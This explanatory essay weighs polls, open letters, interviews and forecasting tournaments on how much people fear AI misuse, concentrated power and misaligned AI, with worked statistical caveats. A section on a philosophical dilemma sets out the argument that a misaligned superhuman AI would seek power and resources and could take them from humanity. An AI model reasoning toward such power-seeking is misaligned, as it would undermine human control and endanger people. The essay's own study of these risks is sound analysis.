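Advocacy groups commission many of the polls on AI, and they usually choose the questions and which results to publicize. The AI Policy Institute, a US think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, had YouGov interview 1,001 people between July 18 and 21, 2023, for one of its first polls. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reports that 72% of voters wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, while 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 86% of all voters believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophic event.

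The institute's aim doesn't make these numbers false, and an established polling company did the interviews. But the 86% agreed only that AI "could" accidentally cause a catastrophe, and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly agree with that. The figure shows that few people rule out such an event, but it doesn't show how many expect one.

The institute's results can be roughly compared with those of polls whose sponsors have no policy aim. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% thought AI could threaten humanity's future, compared with about 75% in the institute's poll. That summer, Pew found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, while 62% in the institute's poll were somewhat or mostly concerned. The institute's figures are 10 to 14 points higher, but some of the difference may come from the wording, or from polling voters instead of all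 adults. In all three polls, worry was more common than its opposite.

Sponsors and researchers with strong views can also influence expert surveys. AI Impacts argues that it has little reason to please its funders, because money for such work has been easy to find, and that much of the money it raised for the survey went to the respondents. That addresses pressure from funders, but a team that already takes extinction seriously may choose to ask about it without any pressure. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say it didn't influence the analysis. Both teams have published their data, so readers can check whether they left out results that didn't suit them. Readers can check an advocacy group's press release in the same way only if the group publishes the full questionnaire and all the answers.

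## What can informal polls, interviews and open letters show?

Informal polls, interviews and open letters can show that some people hold a fear and why, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how the people who took part differ from those who didn't. Commentators still quote them freely, often because no pollster has surveyed the group they are writing about, such as AI company staff.

Few of these sources compare the three fears directly. The forum post *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability* describes a search for work that compared misuse with misalignment. The search found detailed studies of individual dangers but no comparison.

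### A poll before a conference

One informal poll of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on threats to humanity's survival, does compare two of the fears. In February, the organizers asked attendees whether people working on these threats should direct more or fewer resources to each one. Fifty-nine attendees let the organizers publish their answers. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), the average was +0.78 for people using AI to take over, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state, and −0.14 for a takeover by misaligned AI.

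The question was only about where extra effort should go, so the answers don't show that these specialists fear dictators more than rogue AI. One respondent considered all the dangers extremely important and answered according to which ones seemed most neglected. Another wanted to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. Someone could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still answer "less" if she thought enough people were already working on it.

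The average for misaligned AI also combines opposing views. Attendees who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on this risk, while those who expected this later leaned clearly towards spending less.

One reader objected that the organizers had invited people who largely agreed with one another, shown them memos promoting concern about human takeover, and then polled them. An organizer replied that attendees' own votes had pushed those memos up the reading list, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading them, though he didn't have full data on this. Attendees might have answered the same way without the memos, since members of the larger and more varied Delphi panel also chose power centralization as a top concern more often than misalignment. But a poll of 59 invited people can't show what specialists in general think.

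### Forum polls and polls on X

Percentages can hide how few people voted. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry about AI. In a poll there on slowing AI down, 13% of voters wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, and 26% wanted a pause now. Only 39 people voted, so these were five and ten people. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 26% would be about 14 points. *Polls on de accelerating AI*, the post with the results, warns that the sample could be badly biased. A comment under *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* repeated the figures during an argument about what most effective altruists want.

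Polls on X can attract more votes, but that doesn't make up for an unknown audience. When a user with 124,000 followers asked how likely an organized backlash against AI was in the next 20 years, 1,203 people voted, equal to about 1% of the follower count. The user described most of the followers as male, college-educated and "somewhat ornery".

The audience can also change while a poll is open. Suppose 1,000 of a blogger's followers vote, and 30% say they fear misaligned AI more than misuse. A well-known campaigner then reposts the poll, and 1,000 of her followers vote, with 80% choosing misaligned AI. The result rises from 30% to 55% without anyone changing their mind.

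People who answer a forum poll may have just been reading about its subject. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* suspected that its estimates differed from those in surveys of similar groups because either too many people with high estimates had taken part or something had led people to give higher estimates than usual. The commenter mentioned, as one possible factor, that respondents had been following a discussion on the forum.

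Forum polls are more useful for finding out whether a question works. In July 2026, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh asked EA Forum users to agree or disagree with a series of statements about AI (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*). One user at first took a statement to mean its opposite. Another changed an answer considerably after learning from a comment that the statement meant something else. A third didn't know how to answer, because his view could be anything from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions. A pollster would do better to find such problems with a few dozen volunteers than after paying for 2,000 interviews. Woodward replied that more precise questions might discourage people from taking part.

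The phrase "losing control" of AI is as ambiguous as "human control" was in the AP-NORC poll. A campaigner wrote on a forum that voters were surprisingly willing to discuss losing control of AI. Another user argued that most people take the phrase to mean that companies, governments and employers use AI in ways that ordinary people can't influence. If so, a question about losing control partly measures fear of institutional power.

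### Readers of a newspaper

Forums and conferences on AI risk attract people who already think about it. The Epoch Times, a conservative US newspaper, instead polled its own readers, who were not selected for an interest in AI safety. It ran the survey by email and social media on May 6 and 7, 2026, and received 1,063 responses. *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Pointer, 2026) reports how many respondents agreed with each statement, including the six below.

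| Statement | Agreed | Closest fear |
|---|---|---|
| People can use AI to distort information on purpose and at scale | 95% | Misuse |
| Competition makes companies less likely to slow down for safety | 91% | Mostly institutional power |
| Profit-driven AI companies can't be relied on to put truth and safety first | 90% | Partly institutional power |
| AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it | 88% | Misalignment or weak regulation |
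| AI systems will at some point act against human interests | 79% | Misalignment |
| Advanced AI systems will develop objectives that humans did not specify | 76% | Misalignment |

Misuse came first and misalignment last, but the wording helps explain the order, as it does with AI Impacts' list. The first statement is about something people already do with AI, while the last two are predictions about what AI systems *will* do.

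A habit of agreeing with everything can't explain much of the result. One statement expressed the opposite view, that humans will be able to keep control of increasingly advanced AI. Only about 11% of readers agreed with it, so at most about 11% agreed with every statement.

The percentages still don't represent Americans in general, or even the newspaper's readers, because people worried about AI had more reason to reply. But about 800 readers of one newspaper expected AI to have its own aims, which shows that the idea has spread well beyond AI safety circles. When asked about the biggest risk they had met themselves, respondents named more ordinary problems, such as biased or filtered information (31%) and the difficulty of checking whether answers were accurate (27%). A single survey can't support the headline's description of concerns as "growing".

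### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, an interviewer asked 97 machine learning researchers what they thought of arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. Arkose, an AI safety organization, analysed the conversations. Ninety-two of the researchers came from among people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences the year before, and the other five came from recommendations.

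Seventeen of the 97 researchers said that misuse worried them more than misalignment. That is 18% of all the researchers, or 59% of the 29 whose interviews included further discussion of this kind. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how common the view was, because the interviewer didn't ask everyone to compare the two dangers. The count therefore depends on both how many researchers held the view and how many of them happened to mention it. It would be 17 if 60 researchers held the view and 28% of them mentioned it, or if 20 held it and 85% mentioned it.

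The interviews show more about researchers' reasons. The interviewer described an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people. Researchers then said whether they accepted the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Some of those who rejected it expected developers to solve such problems in the normal course of their work, or to catch them in testing before release. Others said that developers wouldn't give a system such a goal, or that alignment need not be perfect. Still others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, which they thought limited how much worse AI could be.

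These answers suggest why a researcher might worry more about misuse than misalignment. Someone who trusts developers to find and fix a system's faulty goals has no similar reason to trust a criminal who uses the working system.

Of the 95 researchers who answered the question, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Five or six months later, 51% of participants said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. An interviewer who explains an argument at length may therefore change the opinion that the interview is supposed to record.

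One person sorted most of the remarks into categories, and nobody checked all of the sorting. The conversations took place before ChatGPT came out, so the balance of opinion may have shifted since.

### Lists of p(doom) figures

Journalists and campaigners often collect the p(doom) figures that well-known people have given in interviews and posts. These figures are hard to compare because "doom" can mean different things, even to one person. An AI safety researcher wrote on a forum in 2026 that he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague who thought human extinction would be about 25% likely after a takeover. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction (0.35 × 0.25). Someone compiling a list could record his p(doom) as either 35% or 9%.

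Asking everyone the same question makes their answers only a little easier to compare. Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security all estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%, and some of this spread reflects disagreement about what to include. One attendee put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

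A list also leaves out people who refuse to give a number and people nobody asked. As in AI Impacts' surveys, a number alone doesn't show which danger the person had in mind.

### How many AI company employees signed?

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

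An analyst has to decide who could have signed before turning such a count into a share. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who took the companies' headcounts from LinkedIn on the day of the launch.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
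| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Other assumptions give quite different shares. If researchers and engineers make up half of Anthropic's staff and nobody else there signed, almost 20% of them signed. The share for Google may be far too high, because at least one signer works at Google Cloud. Google as a whole employs well over 150,000 people, and the 199 signers are about 0.1% of them.

Even with the right headcount, the share of staff who signed would only be a minimum for support. If every signer meant it, at least 9.8% of Anthropic's staff supported the request, but the true figure could be 15% or 90%. An analyst can at least estimate the effect of nonresponse in a survey, whereas an open letter gives people who disagree no way to answer.

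A letter that anyone can sign shows even less. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that over 50,000 people endorsed a call by the non-profit Future of Life Institute for a moratorium on superintelligence. That is more than 40 times the number who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" at launch, but less than 0.001% of the world's population.

Comparing companies is also risky. Anthropic's share is three times as high as OpenAI's. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, but they may also have felt that signing was safe or expected because their chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders signed.

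### What did the signers fear?

It is hard to tell from a signature which danger the signer has in mind. The statement warns that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but otherwise refers only to "emerging risks". Zvi thinks this phrase is deliberately ambiguous, and approves because it lets people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was less happy with it because he suspected that readers would think of today's models hacking into companies, while signers meant future machines that could replace humanity.

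Amodei's case shows how hard it is to infer what people fear from their signatures. At about the time he signed, he was publicly stressing other dangers, as the programmer Simon Willison describes. Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the US has, and that people might use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

The copy of the list saved on launch day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes 70 public comments from signers. On a generous reading, about a dozen mention misaligned AI or a loss of human control, and roughly half as many mention misuse. Most mention neither and are instead about speed, competition or the need for cooperation. The statement itself raises the question of control, so some signers who mentioned it may have been repeating the statement.

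A few comments mention concentrated power, and several of these are about the remedy, a pause or slowdown. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, wrote that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI. He signed because he wanted people to design a better mechanism before a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI down could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned. A count of signatures does not distinguish these two from a colleague who is terrified of superintelligence.

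Employees sign letters about other fears too. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly 1,000 employees of these two companies urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI. At its launch, "Pacing the Frontier" had 521 signatures from the same companies. These counts don't show how much staff fear government power relative to runaway AI. The same person could sign both letters, and the requests were different. Signers of the military letter asked their employers to hold firm in a dispute already under way, while signers of the later one asked a government to prepare for something that might never be necessary.

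### Impressions of what colleagues fear

Insiders sometimes report what everyone around them is worried about. One anonymous Anthropic employee commented that outsiders don't realize "the debate inside the companies" is whether AI will advance itself past human control in two years or four. The comment is useful evidence that some employees talk this way, but its writer hears mainly from colleagues and friends. Jeremy Hadfield, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that he did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet.

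Such impressions can conflict even within a small field. Brazilek and colleagues started their polls partly because people they had talked to had very different ideas of what the alignment community believed. They also put their July statements to a panel of 14 alignment researchers, so they can compare its answers with those of forum users. Neither group is a random sample, but a large gap between them would show that the forum users' answers are a poor guide to the panel's views.

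### Following one audience over time

An informal poll can also detect changes of opinion, but only if the same kind of people answer the same question each time. In a discussion under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the survey team compared its results with a 2020 survey of effective altruists. The earlier survey seemed to have asked how much funding each cause should get, while the later one asked how promising each was. Respondents could rate every cause as very promising, but they couldn't give every cause a larger share of the same budget. A rise in support for work on AI risk between the two surveys might therefore be due only to the change in the question.

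Open letters are even worse at tracking opinion, because more people sign over time. Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatures for "Pacing the Frontier", 17% more than at launch. The total would have grown as the news spread through the companies, even if no employee's level of concern had changed.

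## How should the different estimates be weighed together?

Most of the evidence suggests that people who worry more about one danger from AI also tend to worry more about the others. This matters when comparing the figures because it implies that fear of rogue AI doesn't generally replace worry about fraud or surveillance.

### Does fear of extinction push out other fears?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested some critics' claim that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, run in February, May and June 2024. Participants lived in the US, except for half of those in May, who lived in the UK.

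Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI threatening humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across the texts. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

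The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the average ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, about three of which would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

| What participants rated | Month | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
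| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
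| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the May result on impact supports the critics, and the larger June experiment did not replicate it. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 in June implies a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction, and there is no consistent sign that it made them less worried about anything else.

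The experiments are limited because participants answered soon after reading and could raise every rating at once, whereas a government that spends more on one danger has less money for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether existential risk draws funding and regulators' attention away from present harms. "Immediate harms" included bias and lost jobs as well as misuse, so the experiments didn't test whether fear of misalignment reduces fear of misuse.

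### Why the fears rise together

For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), researchers asked Americans how worried they were about eight possible results of AI, including losing their job, getting a cancer treatment plan from a robot, and scam calls. The answers were consistent enough to form a single scale, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how closely the items on a scale agree. For k items with an average correlation of r, it is approximately

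α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 8 and α = 0.87, the average correlation comes to about 0.46, close to the 0.48 in Travis M.'s study.

Part of this may be a general tendency to worry. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorts Americans into four groups by their pattern of answers about AI. The group least worried about AI also rated driving problems in their community as least severe. Similarly, in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, forecasters who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

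Another likely reason is that people disagree about how powerful AI will become. Someone who expects very capable systems soon has more reason to fear criminals with AI, governments with AI and AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that shows how one belief can affect several forecasts. The survey, conducted in May and June 2026, covered AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public. The median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. Assuming rapid progress also raises the experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 10%. Under the same assumption, they see a roughly one-in-four chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's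 ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

### The trade-off between alignment and misuse

Although the fears rise together, reducing one risk might increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present this as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work.

If such a system is misaligned, it has a reason to acquire power and resources whatever its goal (instrumental convergence), and it may be capable enough to take them from humanity. If developers align it, its operators could use it to rule everyone else.

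The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects to the first half, arguing that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power and that trying to seize it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far superior to its opponents. They add that a goal such as maximizing pleasure has no stopping point, so more power would always help. The system could also use more direct methods at the same time, they say, just as people who drink water to stay alive look after their health in other ways too.

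Another objection is that an AI system might have no overall goal, only habits learned in training. They answer that a system able to do all intellectual work would almost certainly be able to plan, and would then notice that power is useful. Even habits could be dangerous, because training reinforces whichever ones work. They consider the argument credible but not established, and say that settling it would take extensive empirical evidence.

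They don't think the dilemma is inescapable. The misuse risk an alignment technique adds depends on the technique and on who controls the system. Suppose a technique cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 4% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 5% to 8%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen, the technique is worth using, because the total risk falls from 15% to 12%.

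A trade-off between the two risks doesn't imply that people who worry more about one will worry less about the other. Someone who knew all four numbers could sensibly worry about both dangers before and after the change. The trade-off also applies only when comparing equally capable systems. If next year's system is much more capable, both risks might rise, say to 6% and 12%, and people who notice the new capabilities would become more worried about both. So the positive correlations in surveys aren't evidence against the trade-off. To choose between techniques, a funder needs estimates of how each one changes each risk, which surveys of concern don't provide.

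### Five steps for comparing surveys

The following procedure avoids the most common mistakes.

1. Match the population, the date and the meaning of concern. A median probability from researchers in 2023 can't show whether they are more worried than voters who called themselves "very concerned" in 2026. It is easy to get the meaning wrong. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised a report on its own expert panel after readers found an error connected with a question that asked panelists to predict other people's judgements.
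2. Compare ranks within a survey before levels across surveys. A respondent's general tendency to worry affects all her answers, so it matters less for the order of her fears than for their levels.
3. Merge or select categories so that each fear is about equally broad, since splitting a fear across several headings lowers its rank.
4. Adjust for likely nonresponse. The checks on AI Impacts' surveys suggest that worried researchers were perhaps up to 1.5 times as likely to answer as others, which is a reasonable value to try where nobody has checked.
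5. Report a range, and make it wider than the disagreement between respondents. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in expert forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the two variances are equal, the total standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4, times the one calculated from the experts' best guesses alone.

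### Applying the steps to three surveys

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, more people feared humans using AI than autonomous agents, by 52% to 33%, or by 61% to 39% among people who picked one of the two. The poll does not separate fear of criminals from fear of governments and companies. If more than 37% of those who chose humans (19 of the 52 points) had only governments or companies in mind, fear of criminals alone would rank below fear of autonomous agents. If either group was up to 1.5 times as likely to answer as the other, the true value of the 61% would be between 51% and 70%.

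AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers includes one severe scenario for each fear, so no merging is needed. In it, 73% of researchers reported substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups making powerful tools, and 73% did about authoritarian control. For AI with wrongly set goals, the share was between 30% and 71%. This comparison leaves out false information, which drew more concern but is a much milder danger. If people concerned about a scenario were up to 1.5 times as likely to answer the survey as others, the 73% figures could be as low as 64%, and the 30% figure as low as 22%.

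The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues splits misuse, institutional power and misalignment into two risks each, so the figures for each pair have to be combined. Weapons and cyberattacks were a top-three concern for 26.8% of the specialists, and disinformation was for 22.1%. The share who chose at least one of these is between 26.8% (if everyone who chose disinformation also chose weapons and cyberattacks) and 48.9% (if nobody chose both). The same reasoning gives 23.5% to 45.1% for power centralization and competitive dynamics, and 21.6% to 43.2% for dangerous capabilities and misalignment. Some of the specialists put themselves forward, so the lower ends of the ranges in the table again allow for worried people being 1.5 times as likely to take part.

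| Group and question | Misuse | Institutional power | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, September 2026: which concerns you more? | 51–70%, including institutional power | Not separate | 30–49% |
| AI researchers, October 2023: substantial or extreme concern | 64–73% | 64–73% | 22–71% |
| Risk specialists, late 2025: among top three concerns | 20–49% | 17–45% | 16–43% |

Each row has its own scale, so the table doesn't show that researchers fear misuse more than specialists do, and averaging a column would be meaningless. The ranges also leave out sampling error, which would widen them by a few points.

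Fear of what people will do with AI ranks first in the first two rows, although the lead could be tiny. Among specialists, the order is unclear when two headings are counted toward each fear. If dangerous capabilities were counted as misuse instead, misalignment would have at most 21.6% and would clearly trail.

### Mean or median?

AI Impacts' best-known estimate, a 5% chance of extinction, is a median, while the Delphi study's 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is a mean. Part of the gap between two such numbers can come from comparing a median with a mean.

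Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median, 5%, is the middle expert's estimate. The mean, 76% ÷ 5 = 15.2%, is the chance of a disaster if each expert is equally likely to be right. An insurer who trusted all five equally would base the premium on the mean, because the 60% estimate might be correct.

But the mean depends heavily on whether that one expert deserves as much trust as the others. If she misread the question and the surveyors remove her answer, the mean falls from 15.2% to 4%, while the median falls only from 5% to 3%. A survey should report both, along with the spread of answers.

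The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median of many forecasts in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. But the questions researchers could check were short-range, and the method may not suit rare disasters.

### Is expert concern evidence about the risk?

Expert concern is evidence of danger only if experts would be less concerned about a smaller danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI risk is serious, and then learns that most specialists are concerned about it. If specialists would be concerned about 90% of serious risks and 20% of minor ones, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4.5:9, which is a 33% chance. If the field mostly attracts people who were already worried, specialists might be concerned about 60% of minor risks. The odds then rise only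 to 1.5:9, or about a 14% chance.

Saeri and colleagues say their percentages summarize expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Comparing experts with people who have no professional connection to AI is one way to judge how much weight such beliefs deserve.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 participants. About half were experts on AI or other threats, and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on topics such as foreign elections and the price of gold. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing other teams' forecasts. The institute paid them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The table gives the institute's published median forecasts for AI.

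| AI causes | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT came out, so they are dated. The experts' estimates were about six times as high as the superforecasters' for catastrophe by 2100 and eight times as high for extinction. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the tournament, notes that the two groups gave nearly the same estimate, about 0.004%, for extinction from non-human causes such as asteroids. The experts therefore weren't more pessimistic about every risk. Karger also warns that nobody knows how to get reliable estimates of very low probabilities.

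Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about progress in AI than about what would follow, including whether people would regulate dangerous systems or refuse to use them. Experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. A further survey after the tournament asked respondents to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so the timing of AGI explains only a small part of the disagreement.

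Participants in the study reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* hardly changed their minds after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views because events would not soon prove them wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. In a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

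### What newer forecasts show

Superforecasters no longer look like the optimists when the event is less extreme. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. The forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Such errors can occur without misuse or misalignment.

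These forecasts also provide a check on the Delphi study. Experts thought that if such an event happened, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance (0.62 × 0.5) of any event of this size by then. The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone at 21% by 2030. Its financial threshold for a catastrophe was the same, but its death threshold was a million. The panel therefore seems considerably more worried, though its figures are means and it also counted intangible harms.

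Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts with results on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

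All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios of the groups' probabilities would make them about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in climate technology.

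Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk, so people who underestimated progress did not necessarily underestimate danger. Still, faster progress gives people a reason to revise low risk estimates that depended on slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on the institute's panel have raised their expectations of AI's impact since 2025.

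### Which group deserves more trust?

Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, and they were less likely than the tournament's experts to come from circles that worry about AI. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 42% of the experts. However, their record mostly covers questions about the next year or two, often with past cases to learn from. *Is It So Much to Ask* cites a literature review that found no good data on whether such skill carries over to distant events.

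The tournament tried to address this problem by scoring long-range forecasts on how well people predicted other participants' answers. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. This is limited evidence for low estimates because the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters did better on the measure overall because they were better at predicting one another's answers. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their lead may reflect familiarity with one another's views more than skill at predicting the future.

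AI experts know the technology better than superforecasters do, and they were less surprised by its progress. But a global catastrophe would also depend on armies, governments and supply chains, and a computer scientist may know no more about those than a superforecaster does. Selection is also a problem, because about half of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts willing to spend months on such a project were unusually open to strange ideas.

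The public's probability estimates should get the least weight. Members of the public were much less accurate than either group on the tournament's short-range questions, and their estimates of the chance of extinction can change enormously with the format of the question. But polls are the best evidence on questions that people can answer without forecasting skill, such as whether they would accept more surveillance in return for less fraud.

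For some decisions, the choice between experts and superforecasters matters less than you might expect from the gap between their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100.
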